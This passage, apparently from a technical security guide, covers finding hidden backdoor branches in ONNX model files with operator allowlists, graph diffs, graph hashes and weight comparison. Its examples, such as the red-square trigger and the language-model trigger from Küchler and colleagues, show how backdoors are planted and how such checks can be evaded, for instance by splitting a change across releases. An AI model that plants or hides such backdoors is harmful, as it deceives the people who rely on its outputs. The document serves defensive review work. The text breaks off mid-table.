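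ONNX Runtime distinguishes custom operators from contrib operators. Both are outside the ONNX standard, but the runtime includes contrib operators by default, in the domain `com.microsoft`, according to ONNX Runtime's *Contrib ops*. Contrib operators are common in legitimate models. For example, PyTorch's *onnx registry tutorial* shows developers how to make the exporter write the activation function GELU as a `com.microsoft` operator.

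The allowlist should name individual operators. Approving the whole `com.microsoft` domain would also allow the operator for precompiled engines. Accepting every domain that begins with `com.microsoft` would be worse, because it would also allow ONNX Runtime's network operators, which are in `com.microsoft.extensions`.

In ONNX Runtime's example of a custom operator, a separate library defines a C++ class whose `Compute` function runs whenever the runtime reaches the operator's node. The example function adds two tensors, but `Compute` is compiled code and could do anything the program has permission to do. Two computers can also have different libraries that define the same operator. An allowlist entry for a custom operator should therefore include a checksum of the approved library.

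Some custom operators run Python. An older feature, PyOp, let a model file specify which code to run. ONNX Runtime's *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)* explains that the node's attributes named a Python module and a class, and the runtime called that class. The module had to be on the computer already, and developers had to build the runtime themselves with the option `--enable_language_interop_ops`. The guide now marks PyOp as unsupported. Sun removed the option from ONNX Runtime in *Delete pyop (#21094)* because the code no longer worked with the latest version of NumPy, Python's main numerical library, and only one test pipeline still used it.

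A current build can't run PyOp, but an old custom build might. Every PyOp node needed a unique domain, such as `pyopmulti_1`, so a list of forbidden domains could easily miss one. An allowlist rejects PyOp even if no one anticipated it.

With the newer method, the loading program determines which code runs. In ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions*, a developer writes a function that inverts a matrix and registers it under the name Inverse. The model file refers to that name but can't select a different function. A reviewer has to read the program to find out what Inverse does.

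**Precompiled engines.** Preparing a large language model for a neural processing unit, a chip designed for such models, can take tens of minutes. To avoid repeating this each time a program starts, ONNX Runtime can save the compiled result and refer to it from a node called EPContext. According to *OnnxRuntime EP Context Cache Feature Design*, the node can contain the compiled binary in an attribute or give the path to a separate file, which is ONNX Runtime's default when saving.

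In either case, a list of operators shows one EPContext node in place of all the nodes compiled into the binary. Any parts that the chip can't run stay in the file as ordinary nodes, so a reviewer may see a readable graph with a piece missing. Optional attributes record the original model's file name and the compiler version, but anyone who edits the file can change them.

A team can handle this by first checking the ordinary ONNX file, then compiling it on its own machines and recording checksums of the resulting `.onnx` file and any separate binary. It has no comparable way to check an EPContext node in a downloaded model.

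The operators in ONNX Runtime's *Azure Execution Provider (Preview)* send data to a remote model and return its answer. One example is an ONNX model whose only node, OpenAIAudioToText, sends a sound recording to OpenAI for transcription. The program running the model supplies the recording and a secret access token as inputs. The node's `model_uri` attribute sets the address they are sent to, so someone who changed it could receive both.

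These operators work only in ONNX Runtime programs that have registered a separate library, onnxruntime-extensions, and the feature is still in preview. But many programs may register that library for other reasons, such as processing text or audio. If a team needs one of the network operators, the policy should check the exact address as well as the operator's name.

### The person detector

The hidden branch in the person detector by Ring and Divyanshu is a good test for an allowlist, because they published the code of both versions. With dropout switched off, the clean version implies 13 nodes of five types, although an exporter may add a few more to handle shapes:

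| Operator | Nodes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Conv | 3 | Three convolution layers |
| Relu | 4 | One after each convolution and one after the first fully connected layer |
| MaxPool | 3 | One after each convolution |
| Reshape | 1 | Turns the image data into a single row |
| Gemm | 2 | Two fully connected layers |

The trigger is a red square of two by two pixels. The added code selects those four pixels from each color channel and checks whether red is close to 1 and green and blue are close to 0. It combines the 12 results with a logical "and". If all 12 checks pass, it replaces the model's two scores with 100 for "no person" and −100 for "person".

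In ONNX, this requires nodes that select part of a tensor, compare numbers and combine true/false values, followed by a Where node that picks the final scores. Their exact names depend on the exporter. None is among the five permitted types, so an allowlist for this model rejects the file at the first one. The program can do this without being given the trigger or running the model.

The same check would be much weaker for a more complex model. A configuration file on Hugging Face lists about 50 operators used by an exported speech model, including Slice, Equal, Less, And, Where and RandomNormalLike. An allowlist made from that model would permit nearly every operator the red-square branch needs.

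Language models often need Where to handle padding, and If nodes can also be legitimate. For example, a text generator might use an If node to run a longer calculation for the first word than for later ones. Banning these operators everywhere would block many harmless models, and reviewers would soon get used to approving exceptions.

### Choosing between answers with permitted arithmetic

An allowlist that excludes Where, If and all comparison operators can still let through a hidden branch. Multiplication, addition and subtraction are enough to select between the normal answer and the attacker's, as in the earlier example of a credit score changed from 0.31 to 0.95.

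The detector doesn't need a comparison either. Let g be its result, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. For the red square, let s be the total distance of the 12 color values from pure red. Ordinary digital images store each value in steps of 1/255, so s is either zero or at least 1/255. The detector can therefore be

$$g = \max(0,\; 1-255\,s)$$

which is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, apart from rounding. Because red can't exceed 1 and the other two colors can't fall below 0, s is just a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. A convolution followed by Relu computes exactly this kind of expression, and both operators are on the person detector's list. Langford and colleagues built more general detectors from arithmetic in the same way.

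Removing multiplication and addition from the list would hardly help, since most modern networks need them. The person detector's short list has neither Mul nor Add, but it includes Gemm, which multiplies two matrices and adds a third input, normally a fixed bias. If the graph calculates that third input from the image instead, Gemm can add a large correction to the normal scores whenever g is 1.

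Rules about positions can catch some of these versions. For the person detector, a policy could require the third input of every Gemm node to be an initializer, allow only one node to read the image, and fix the number of nodes at 13. But as the rules become more specific, they come closer to describing one particular graph, and comparing it with a trusted copy would then be simpler.

A file that passes an allowlist uses only permitted operators, provided the collector read every part of the file and the runtime interprets operator names as the allowlist does. If the list excludes custom code, precompiled engines and network calls, the model also can't use those operators to run someone else's program or contact a server. This helps protect the computer that runs the model, but it doesn't show whether the model's outputs, such as credit scores, have been manipulated.

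### Lists built for other purposes

**Reduced runtimes.** Phone apps often need a small runtime, so ONNX Runtime lets developers leave out the code for operators their models don't use. Developers list the operators to keep in a file, with lines such as `ai.onnx;12;Add,Cast,Concat,Squeeze`, and build the runtime with `--include_ops_by_config`. This is meant to save space, but it also enforces the list when a model runs. A runtime built without the code for Loop can't run a Loop node, even if a faulty collector missed it.

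This makes a reduced runtime a good second layer, but it has to include every operator that any model in the app needs, and it doesn't by itself stop the program from registering a library of custom operators. The documented build command also skips the runtime's tests, so a team should run its own.

ONNX Runtime's smallest version, the basic minimal build, can't read ONNX files. Developers first convert them to the runtime's own ORT format, and the optimizations happen during that conversion instead of when the program starts. This makes the graph less likely to change after deployment, but the conversion can itself change it. A team should run its allowlist on the ONNX file and then test the converted model.

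Chip makers publish lists of operators that their tools can convert. Version 4.1.0 of *MCU*, STMicroelectronics' list for microcontrollers, includes about 150 operators, among them some older and training-related ones. It omits If, Loop, Scan and the random operators, so a model that uses any of them needs changes before it can run on these chips.

However, the list includes Equal, Greater, Slice, And, Where, Add, Sub and Mul, so checking operator names alone would not keep the red-square branch off the chip. STMicroelectronics also restricts tensor sizes and data types, and its tool removes some nodes, such as Dropout, during conversion. The list shows what will work on the hardware, and a company could use it as the starting point for a shorter security list.

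**Proof systems.** *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes a system that mathematically proves a model was run correctly, and others can check the proof without repeating the calculation. The system supports only a subset of ONNX, mainly arithmetic, common activation functions, two comparisons and operations that reshape or multiply tensors. That subset includes Add, Sub and Mul, which are enough to select between two answers. If the model contains a hidden branch, the proof also confirms that the branch ran correctly.

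### SONNX, a safety profile

An allowlist entry is only as precise as the operator's definition, and ONNX definitions leave some details open. This matters most in fields such as aviation, where a manufacturer has to show regulators that the software on board behaves like the model its engineers tested. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail:

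| Level | What the description fixes | Example of what it settles |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formula | The result is a + b |
| SL1 | Number formats and their limits | What happens to 127 + 1 when the largest number is 127 |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary step | Whether to compute (a + b) + c or a + (b + c) |
| SL3 | The hardware operations and rounding | Whether a multiplication and an addition share one rounding step |

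At the last level, the deployed model gives exactly the same predictions as the original. Reaching this level takes a lot of resources, and most projects can accept small differences. Valot and colleagues, of Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose calculating how large a difference the model's accuracy requirements allow. Suppose an altitude model may be wrong by at most 10 meters, and the original is never wrong by more than 8 meters on the test data. The deployed version can then differ from the original by up to 2 meters on that data and still meet the requirement.

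An ONNX community working group called Safe ONNX, or SONNX, is writing a stricter version of the format for such uses. *SONNX* (Jenn, 2026) describes the aim as meeting industrial and safety requirements without departing from the ONNX standard. The group's members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the software company Critical Software.

SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a collection of specifications and code that accompanies a 2026 paper, describes each operator in words, formulas and examples. Each description lists ONNX's restrictions separately from those that SONNX adds. The researchers then write two formal versions in Why3, a system for proving programs correct. One states the mathematics, and the other is a detailed program that works on data laid out as in C. They prove that the program does what the mathematics requires, and Why3 generates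 C code from the program. Users of the C code still have to trust that translation and the C compiler.

The collection covers only some operators, such as addition, sigmoid, convolution and matrix multiplication. It also specifies one small model, a logistic regression.

A second 2026 paper applies the method to whole graphs. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the paper's mathematical version leaves some freedom in how the graph executes, while the detailed program is deterministic. The researchers proved that the program agrees with the mathematical version. Critical Software, which contributed to both papers, presents them as an important step. The most immediate use is probably testing. A team can run the same inputs through the verified code and a faster runtime, and investigate any operator whose results differ.

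An allowlist based on SONNX could reject operators whose behavior is unclear, as well as those that seem dangerous. This would help with accidental errors, especially when an exporter and a runtime interpret an operator differently. It would do much less against a hidden branch, because an attacker can build one from verified operators such as multiplication.

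## Comparing two exports with a graph diff

A graph diff lists the differences between two computational graphs. If one is a trusted baseline, a reviewer can concentrate on what is new instead of judging every node. A diff can also reveal a hidden branch that uses only permitted operators, because it detects changes rather than particular operators.

### Which exports to compare

A team that receives an ONNX file along with the model's source code and checkpoint can review the code, run its own export and compare the result with the file it received. Any differences may come from the supplier's tools or from later edits to the file. Many publishers provide only the ONNX file, which makes this comparison impossible.

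A team can also compare each release with the previous one. If the developers say they only retrained the model, the weights should change and the nodes should not, so a new Where node would need an explanation.

Comparing a graph before and after optimization isolates the optimizer's changes, including the kinds of faults that Louloudakis and Rajan found. Optimizers often merge nodes, but they do not normally add a new path from the input.

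The table shows which comparison would reveal a hidden branch, assuming that the source review missed it and that the team's own exporter is clean:

| Where the branch entered | Received file and own export | New release and last release | Before and after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, before the last release | No | No | No |
| Source code, since the last release | No | Yes | No |
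| Supplier's exporter, or an edit to the exported file | Yes | If the last release lacks it | No |
| Optimizer | If it ran before delivery | If the last release lacks it | Yes |

Exporting the same model twice with different example inputs can also be useful. PyTorch once added a tool for this to its older exporter. The tool exported a graph for each set of inputs and reported any discrepancies, since the graphs should normally be the same. A team can do this by hand with the current exporter. For the fraud model whose threshold of 0.5 became a constant, a second export with a threshold of 0.7 would have the same nodes but a different constant, which shows that the exporter has fixed the value.

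### File hashes

The strictest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a secure checksum such as SHA-256. If two files have the same hash, they are identical for all practical purposes. Hashing works well for checking that a copy arrived intact, as long as the team also hashes any external data files.

Separate exports of the same model often have different hashes. PyTorch's metadata can include file paths, for example, so exporting from another folder may change the file. The protobuf format can also cause differences. Protobuf's *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* explains that the same contents can produce different bytes after someone updates the library, changes the program or builds it with other settings.

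A byte-for-byte match is still possible in a controlled environment. The ONNX project's README on GitHub lists the conditions for reproducing ONNX's own software packages: the same source revision, dependency versions, toolchain, target platform and build configuration. Fixing the timestamp alone is not enough. The same conditions make sense for exporting a model. If the exports still don't match, that is only a reason to investigate further.

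### Removing harmless differences

Normalization rewrites both graphs into a common form before the comparison. Each step removes some noise, but it can also remove evidence:

| Step | Noise it removes | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rename values | `relu` in one file and `val_12` in the other | Swapped inputs, if the step also renames the graph's inputs |
| Sort nodes | Independent nodes in a different order | Very little |
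| Delete metadata | File paths, source lines and tool versions | Changed settings that the loading program reads |
| Move constants | The same number as a Constant node or an initializer | Little, if the diff compares the values |
| Inline functions | A function call in one file and its nodes in the other | A function that the runtime replaces with its own code |
| Match opset versions | Different versions of the same operator | A change in what the operator does |

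ONNX's `onnx_ir` library has ready-made passes for many of these steps, and its `PassManager` can run them in sequence and repeat them. But the passes are general-purpose, and their defaults don't always suit a security review.

The naming pass only makes names unique. It doesn't give matching values in two files the same name, so a team has to write that step itself. That step should leave the names of the graph's inputs and outputs unchanged. Suppose a credit model has two inputs of the same shape, `income` and `debt`, and someone swaps their names in one export. A normalizer that renames inputs by position would make the two files look the same, but a program that supplies data by name would now send each number to the wrong place.

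PyTorch's exporter can rename inputs and outputs too. It stores the original names in metadata, according to Debian's copy of the exporter's code, *_ir_passes.py*. A reviewer can use that metadata to explain some name changes, provided the normalizer works on a copy of the file and the original still has its metadata.

The sorting pass puts each node after the nodes it depends on. But it keeps independent nodes in their existing order, so two equivalent graphs can still differ after sorting. The metadata pass clears metadata from nodes, graphs and functions but not from the model itself, according to the ONNX source code. Keeping the model-level entries is useful for review because some programs read class names from them, and a changed class name can turn a correct prediction into a wrong label.

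The most important default is the size limit in ONNX's pass for moving constants out of Constant nodes, which moves only tensors with at least 16 numbers unless the developer lowers the limit. A threshold is usually a single number, so it would stay in its Constant node. The pass also skips the bodies of model-local functions, so it should run after inlining. Another pass removes initializers from the list of graph inputs. This makes files easier to compare but hides that a calling program could have replaced those values, so the reviewer should compare the input lists before running it.

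Exporting again is the best way to match **opset versions**, because an operator's default behavior can change between them. For example, Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, normalizes by default over all dimensions from the second onward in versions before 13, but only over the last dimension in version 13. The results are the same for a table of scores but can differ for a three-dimensional tensor. A graph normalizer that ignores the version would treat the two nodes as equal. Writing out each operator's default settings, which `onnx_ir` can also do, should expose the difference.

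Too much normalization before a diff can make two graphs harder to compare. ONNX Simplifier's *onnxsim 0.8.1* describes a tool that repeatedly optimizes a graph and precomputes its constant parts until nothing changes. By default it treats weights as constants, so it may merge a batch normalization into the preceding convolution and change the stored weights. PyPI's *Diff your ONNXs*, which describes the comparison tool DiffONNX, strongly recommends against simplifying models before comparing them, because their nodes may no longer match one to one. Optimizers are also among the tools that a diff is supposed to check.

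### Hashing a normalized graph

A graph hash summarizes the calculation instead of the file's bytes. One way to build it is to give each node a hash that depends on the hashes of its inputs:

$$h(v)=H\big(\text{operator}_v,\;\text{attributes}_v,\;h(u_1),\ldots,h(u_k)\big)$$

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the operator includes its domain and version, and u₁ to uₖ are the node's inputs in order. The hash of an initializer covers its type, shape and numbers, and the hash of a graph input covers its name, type and shape. Combining the hashes of the graph's outputs gives one value for the whole graph.

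In the two-layer network from the beginning (Gemm, Relu, Gemm, Sigmoid), losing the Relu node changes the second Gemm's input, so the hashes of the second Gemm and the Sigmoid change. The first Gemm keeps its hash. A reviewer can follow the graph from the input to find the first node with no match in the baseline. The formula doesn't use internal names or the order of nodes in the file, so differences in either need no separate handling.

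The hash also has to cover subgraphs and record which output of a node feeds the next one. It leaves out nodes that don't contribute to a graph output, so the program should list them separately.

Helbling's *Directed Graph Hashing* (2020) applies the same principle to graphs that can contain loops, where a simple calculation would never finish. ONNX graphs have no such loops, so the simple calculation works. *FlexiBERT* (2022) used a related method to remove duplicate language model designs from a large collection of candidates. It combined each node's hash with those of its input and output, then hashed the results together.

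Protobuf's developers recommend that anyone who needs such a fingerprint write a function that names every field. A generic function can't reliably handle unknown fields because it can't interpret them. ONNX's loader keeps unknown fields, so a strict team could reject any file that contains one.

General graph libraries offer another kind of hash. NetworkX's *weisfeiler_lehman_graph_hash* repeatedly combines each node's label with those of its neighbors, three times by default. The developer has to supply operator names as node labels and input positions as connection labels. Without the positions, a − b and b − a could have the same hash. Version 3.5 of NetworkX changed the hashes of directed graphs because earlier versions did not distinguish incoming from outgoing connections, so a team that stores these hashes has to record the library version with them.

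### Matching field by field

A hash can show that two graphs differ, but a reviewer usually needs a list of the differences. The tool onnx-diff compares initializers, inputs, outputs, nodes and other fields, and counts how many match.

In CSDN's *使用onnx-diff 对比两个onnx模型*, a Chinese blog post about the tool, a developer compared two versions of the object detector YOLOv5. One was an export of the official model, and the other came from a demo for Rockchip's processors. PyPI's *onnxdiff*, the description of a similarly named tool, gives another example:

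| | YOLOv5 | onnxdiff's example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching nodes | 117 of 392 and 117 of 201 | 77 of 176 and 77 of 199 |
| Matching initializers | 0 of 142 and 0 of 122 | 17 of 55 and 17 of 59 |
| Matching graph inputs | 0 of 1 and 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 and 0 of 4 |
| Overall score | 91.8% | 99.9% |

The scores don't measure the share of matching parts. In the second example, the score is almost perfect even though fewer than half the nodes match and the graphs have different numbers of inputs. A score above some threshold is not a good reason to approve a model. Even an accurate percentage would be misleading, since 20 malicious nodes make up only 1% of a graph with 2,000.

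Field-by-field matching also produces a lot of noise. If an exporter renames one value, the node that produces it and every node that uses it no longer match. The YOLOv5 developer concluded that the demo file came from another version of the model, which would explain many of the mismatches but would not show that all of them were harmless.

PyPI's *onnx-diff* still describes version 0.1.2 of the package as "Work in progress". ecosyste.ms' *onnx-diff* lists only 154 downloads in one month, more than two years after the latest release. Before relying on the package, a team should test it on pairs of files with known differences.

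### Aligning two graphs by edit distance

An edit distance is the lowest total penalty for turning one sequence into another by pairing, removing and adding items. Spelling checkers use it to find the closest word. Edit distance works well when an optimizer merges two nodes, because everything after the merged node can still line up.

The comparison command in onnx_diagnostic, a set of tools for investigating ONNX exports, lists each model's initializers, inputs, nodes and outputs and aligns the two lists. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i items of list a with the first j items of list b. The source code of onnx_diagnostic uses these costs:

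$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j-1)+c(a_i,b_j) & \text{pair the two items}\\ D(i-1,j)+1001 & \text{remove } a_i\\ D(i,j-1)+1000.1 & \text{add } b_j\end{cases}$$

The starting value is D(0, 0) = 0, and c measures how different two items are.

The documentation applies this to a small image model before and after optimization. The original has 20 items: nine initializers, one input, nine nodes and one output. The optimizer merges a Conv node and the Relu after it into one FusedConv node, which leaves 19 items:

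| Before optimization | After optimization | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine initializers and the input | The same | 0 | 0 |
| Conv, with output `conv2d` | FusedConv, with output `relu` | 197 | 197 |
| Relu, with output `relu` | Nothing | 1,001 | 1,198 |
| The last seven nodes and the output | The same | 0 | 1,198 |

The cost of 197 is 100 for the different operators plus 97 for the different output names. Both amounts are low because Conv and FusedConv are on the tool's short list of related operators.

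The alignment in the table has the lowest total penalty. Relu and FusedConv have outputs with the same name, but pairing them would bring the total to 51,101, because the tool adds 50,100 for pairing a convolution with an unrelated operator and the rest for removing Conv. Removing both old nodes and adding FusedConv would give a total of 3,002.1.

A reviewer should read the rows and ignore the total, which doesn't measure danger. The reviewer should then check that FusedConv applies Relu, because a node attribute sets that function and onnx_diagnostic doesn't compare attributes. The distance would still be 1,198 if the optimizer had chosen the wrong function.

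The tool also ignores which inputs a node uses. Suppose someone edits the two-layer network so that the second Gemm reads Y1 instead of Y2. Nothing uses the Relu node's result anymore, so the second matrix multiplication directly follows the first. But the Relu node stays in the file, and every operator, output name, type and shape is the same as before, so the distance is zero. A node hash or a comparison of the nodes' input lists would catch this change.

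The graph diff also doesn't compare subgraphs or model-local functions. These gaps are understandable in a tool designed to show developers what an export option changed, on the assumption that both files represent the same model. A security review needs a second tool alongside it.

Alignment takes fairly little compute. Two lists of 10,000 items have 100 million possible pairs, but onnx_diagnostic normally compares only items within about 50 positions of each other, or roughly a million pairs. It widens this range if the lists differ more in length. One disadvantage is that a block that has only moved appears as removed in one place and added in another, because alignment preserves the order of both lists.

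Another version of this method runs the models. sdpython's *command lines* shows a tool that gives both models the same inputs, summarizes each intermediate result as four letters such as AABB, and aligns the results. This helps find where two exports begin to differ. If a hidden branch is inactive, the final outputs will match, but the calculations that check for its trigger may still appear as extra rows.

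### General graph matching

Flattening a graph into a list loses some information about its connections. General graph matching looks for the best correspondence between the nodes and connections of the two graphs. It can recognize a block that has moved, but the number of possible matches grows very quickly with the size of the graphs.

The clean person detector from Ring and Divyanshu's experiment has 13 nodes. Ignoring their operators, there are 13! ways to pair them with the 13 nodes of another copy, or about 6.2 billion. Pairing only nodes with the same operator reduces this to

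$$3!\times4!\times3!\times1!\times2!=1{,}728$$

for the three Conv, four Relu, three MaxPool, one Reshape and two Gemm nodes. Most real models have far more nodes, and many repeat the same block dozens of times.

Finding the smallest set of changes between two arbitrary graphs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether two ONNX graphs are exactly the same is much easier, because each node's inputs have a fixed order and a program can compare hashes.

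DiffONNX uses an approximation called graph kernels, which compare patterns such as small groups of connected nodes and give a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score may help judge whether two models belong to the same family. It has the same weakness as the other scores for approving a release, because a small malicious change can leave most patterns intact.

The most tolerant methods check whether two different graphs compute the same function. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a system called Emerge that combines both graphs into one and groups nodes it treats as equivalent. It uses rewrite rules, which equate small arrangements of operators that always give the same result. For example, a rule could equate Conv followed by Relu with a FusedConv whose activation is Relu. If the rules show that the two models' outputs are equivalent, the optimizer's changes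 need no further explanation.

For security, such a rule has to hold for every input, not only those in a test, since a hidden branch can leave two graphs agreeing on almost every input. If the system can't connect the outputs, the models may still be equivalent, because the system may just lack a rule.

### Comparing the weights

A diff that compares only nodes will miss changed weights. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a study of attacks on machine-learning infrastructure, compared a clean image classifier with one altered to misclassify a chosen group of inputs. Both files were 42.65 MB, with the same 49 nodes in the same order and 42 initializers of the same shapes. One version of the attack edited a weight tensor without training and had a success rate of 38.19%.

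Core Epoch's *kenosis-cli 1.1.1* (2026) includes a diff command that reports file size, weight size, parameter and node counts, and changes in data types. For this pair, it would show two identical columns. onnx_diagnostic wouldn't detect the edited weights either, because it compares only the types and shapes of initializers.

The remedy is to hash every constant tensor, including those in attributes and subgraphs. Two exports from the same checkpoint, with the same number format and no optimization, should have bit-identical weights, so the comparison needs no tolerance and can reveal even a single changed initializer.

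Optimized files take more work to compare. When an optimizer merges batch normalization into a convolution, the reviewer can calculate the expected weights from the baseline and compare them with the stored ones. In the earlier example, the stored weights should be 6 and −2, apart from rounding. Converting weights to a smaller number format changes them more, so repeating the conversion on the baseline is better than choosing a generous tolerance.

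After retraining, nearly every weight is different. A diff can still confirm that the weights' shapes match, but it can't distinguish a trained backdoor from ordinary learning. It can also check constants that training should not change, such as thresholds and lists of positions. These are worth comparing separately, because a change to one is easy to overlook among millions of changed weights.

### What the diff shows for the person detector

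Ring and Divyanshu published graphs of their person detector with and without the hidden branch. The clean graph is a single path from the image to the two scores. In the altered graph, further paths leave the image to check its color channels, and a group of nodes chooses the final answer. With a clean baseline, a diff would show roughly this, where plus signs mark additions:

```
  image -> Conv -> Relu -> MaxPool -> ... -> Gemm -> normal scores
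+ image -> select corner pixels -> compare colors -> combine -> match
+ match, normal scores, fixed scores -> Where -> output
```

With node hashes, all 13 original nodes should match, because the branch changes neither their inputs nor their weights, so only the additions would show up as differences. onnx_diagnostic would probably produce a slightly messier result. The last Gemm produces the graph's output in the clean file, but the Where node does in the altered one. If the output keeps its name, the Gemm result needs a new one. The tool's penalty for a different name is normally 9,997, while the penalty for removing the old Gemm and adding it again is lower, at 2,001.1, so a reviewer would see the same layer listed once as removed and once as added.

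Two changes should attract attention even before anyone understands the details. Only the first convolution used to read the image, but now other nodes read it too. The last layer's result also now passes through a Where node before it reaches the output.

The reviewer can also reconstruct most of the trigger from the diff, because the added nodes contain the position and color of the red square. They can then put such a square in a test image to confirm what the branch does.

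This works only if the baseline predates the branch, because Ring and Divyanshu added it to the PyTorch code.

### A trusted graph for training

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) proposed comparing graphs during training. They considered an attacker who changes the code that calculates the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker's code creates images with a trigger and adds a second term to the loss, which gets smaller when the model gives the attacker's answer to those images.

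Calculating that term requires running the model an extra time, which adds operations to the training graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defense works as follows:

1. An expert builds and checks a clean training graph.
2. The developers sign it and publish it with the model's code.
3. At every training step, a program compares the current graph with the trusted one and requires an exact match.

The program has to check every step, because the attack can work well even if it runs only occasionally. Counting the loss calculations isn't enough, since malicious code can compute a loss without calling the usual loss function. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype for viewing and comparing graphs and illustrated the difference with ResNet18.

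The defense assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and can't alter the trusted graph. The researchers who proposed it acknowledged that malicious code might be able to update the model without changing the graph, but they knew of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate on its main task.

The proposed comparison of training graphs complements a diff of exported files. The attack leaves its backdoor in the weights, and an exporter for inference omits the loss calculation, so the exported graph could have exactly the same nodes as a clean one. But comparing training graphs would not catch someone who edits the ONNX file afterward.

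An exact match is also easier to require during training, when the same program builds the graph repeatedly, than between two ONNX exports, which may come from different computers and versions of PyTorch.

### False alarms

There seem to be no published false-alarm rates for graph diffs of ONNX exports. The documentation for onnx-diff, onnx_diagnostic and DiffONNX gives none, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report one for their training check. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* recommends adding reproducible builds and comparisons of intermediate graphs to automated release pipelines. A team that does this will have to measure for itself how many harmless changes its reviewers must read.

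The team can measure the false-alarm rate by exporting unchanged models repeatedly, on different computers and with each version of PyTorch it plans to use, and counting the diffs that aren't empty. If 6 of 40 harmless exports produce an alarm, the rate is 15%. Even with no alarms in 40 exports, the true rate could still be about 7%. The team should also plant harmless test changes, such as an extra branch, a reconnected input and a single altered weight, to check whether the diff detects them.

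The rate will depend heavily on the tools. PyTorch changed its default exporter in version 2.9, which could easily have produced a long diff for a model that nobody had edited. It makes sense to upgrade the exporter and change the model in separate releases. Otherwise a malicious node may be one of hundreds of differences that reviewers attribute to the upgrade.

### When the baseline is compromised

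If a colleague planted a branch in the source code before the first release, every export from that code contains it. The diff between any two exports is empty and their graph hashes match because the graphs are the same, so a match is not evidence that the model is clean.

Exporting from reviewed source code is supposed to prevent this, but reviewers can miss a branch. Briglia and colleagues showed 14 people clean and backdoored implementations of Qwen3-VL and BLIP and asked which they preferred, without mentioning backdoors. Eight chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL, ten chose the backdoored BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern.

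The researchers then told the participants that a backdoor might be present. Only one person identified the one in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several people marked harmless code as suspicious. With only 14 participants, the true success rate for BLIP could plausibly be as high as 19%, but even at that rate, manual review would be a weak way to establish a trusted baseline. The participants inspected the files by hand, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done with a diff and a copy they knew to be clean.

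An independent baseline offers better protection. Someone who hasn't seen the team's code could rebuild the model from its published description, load the same weights and export it. A branch planted in one codebase would then be missing from the other. This is quick for a small network like the person detector but takes much more effort for a large language model. Two untampered implementations of a large model may also differ in many places, so the reviewer would need one of the more tolerant methods.

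Once someone approves a diff that contains a hidden branch, the branch becomes part of the next baseline, and diffs against that baseline won't show it. An attacker could also add the detector in one release and connect it to the output in another, so that neither change looks serious. Teams should keep old baselines and occasionally compare the current model with one from several releases ago, so that changes made in separate releases appear in a single diff.

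## Looking for hidden branches without a trusted copy

A team that receives an ONNX file without the source code, the checkpoint or an earlier release has nothing to compare it with. To find a hidden branch, the team has to test the model, read its graph or use a tool that analyzes either.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Ring and Divyanshu's person detector shows how unlikely testers are to find a trigger by chance. Its hidden branch reads a square of two by two pixels in three color channels, so the trigger fixes 12 values. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each value has 256 possible levels. If a tester generates images with uniformly random values, the probability that any one image matches is

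$$P=\left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^{12}=2^{-96}\approx 10^{-29}$$

A computer testing a billion of these images every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 0.5% chance of finding the trigger. Many test scripts use random decimal numbers instead of 8-bit images. These inputs are even less likely to find it, because they almost never contain the exact zeros that the branch requires in the green and blue channels.

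Neighboring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar colors. If one corner pixel is pure red, the three next to it probably are too, so a photograph is much more likely to match than the formula suggests. But pure red means the maximum red value with no green or blue. A photographed red car or road sign nearly always has some green and blue, because of lighting, camera noise and image compression. Pure red is more common in logos and screenshots, which a person detector's test set is unlikely to include.

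Suppose one test image in 100,000 has a pure red corner. A set of 5,000 images then has about a 5% chance of containing one. Even if it does, that image would add at most one error to the about 1,160 the model makes anyway. It would add none if the image has no person in it, because the attacker's answer, "no person", would be correct.

Guessing the style of the trigger helps more than adding random images. A tester could take a few photographs and paste a colored square into one corner at a time, trying eight strong colors in each of the four corners, for only 32 versions of each photograph. This would expose the red-square branch even if the pasted square were larger than the trigger, because the branch reads only four pixels. But an attacker could evade this test by choosing an unusual shade of gray or a position slightly away from the corner.

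Some triggers are less exact. Küchler and colleagues built a branch for language models that adds up some internal values from the start of a prompt and activates if the total is within 0.01 of a stored constant. Other prompts can produce a total in that range by accident. If the totals were spread evenly over a range of 100, about one prompt opening in 5,000 would activate the branch. A large and varied test set might activate it, if the tester also sent prompts in batches.

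### How well people find backdoors

Two studies have measured how well people recognize hidden branches. Both used Python model code, not ONNX graphs.

Only one of the 14 participants in the July 2026 study by Briglia and colleagues found a backdoor, and that was after a warning. The participants were ten PhD students, a master's student and three people from industry. They had 15 minutes to compare four files and another five minutes after the warning.

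The task was easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers handed over the exact files that contained the backdoors and nobody had to search a whole repository. The added code made up 1% to 1.5% of each file and imitated the style around it. Participants explained their preferences between versions by mentioning things like coding style, the arrangement of imports and how modular the code seemed. But five minutes is very little time for a security review, and a professional auditor would presumably take longer. Briglia and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence, which seems right for a sample of this size.

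Langford and colleagues ran the earlier study with 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. In the first part, participants had a minute to read each of two models and then chose the one they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored model 12 times out of 36.

In the second part, Langford and colleagues explained what an architectural backdoor was and gave participants two minutes to look for one in each model. The results varied a lot between models:

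| Backdoored model | Times viewed | Times someone found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
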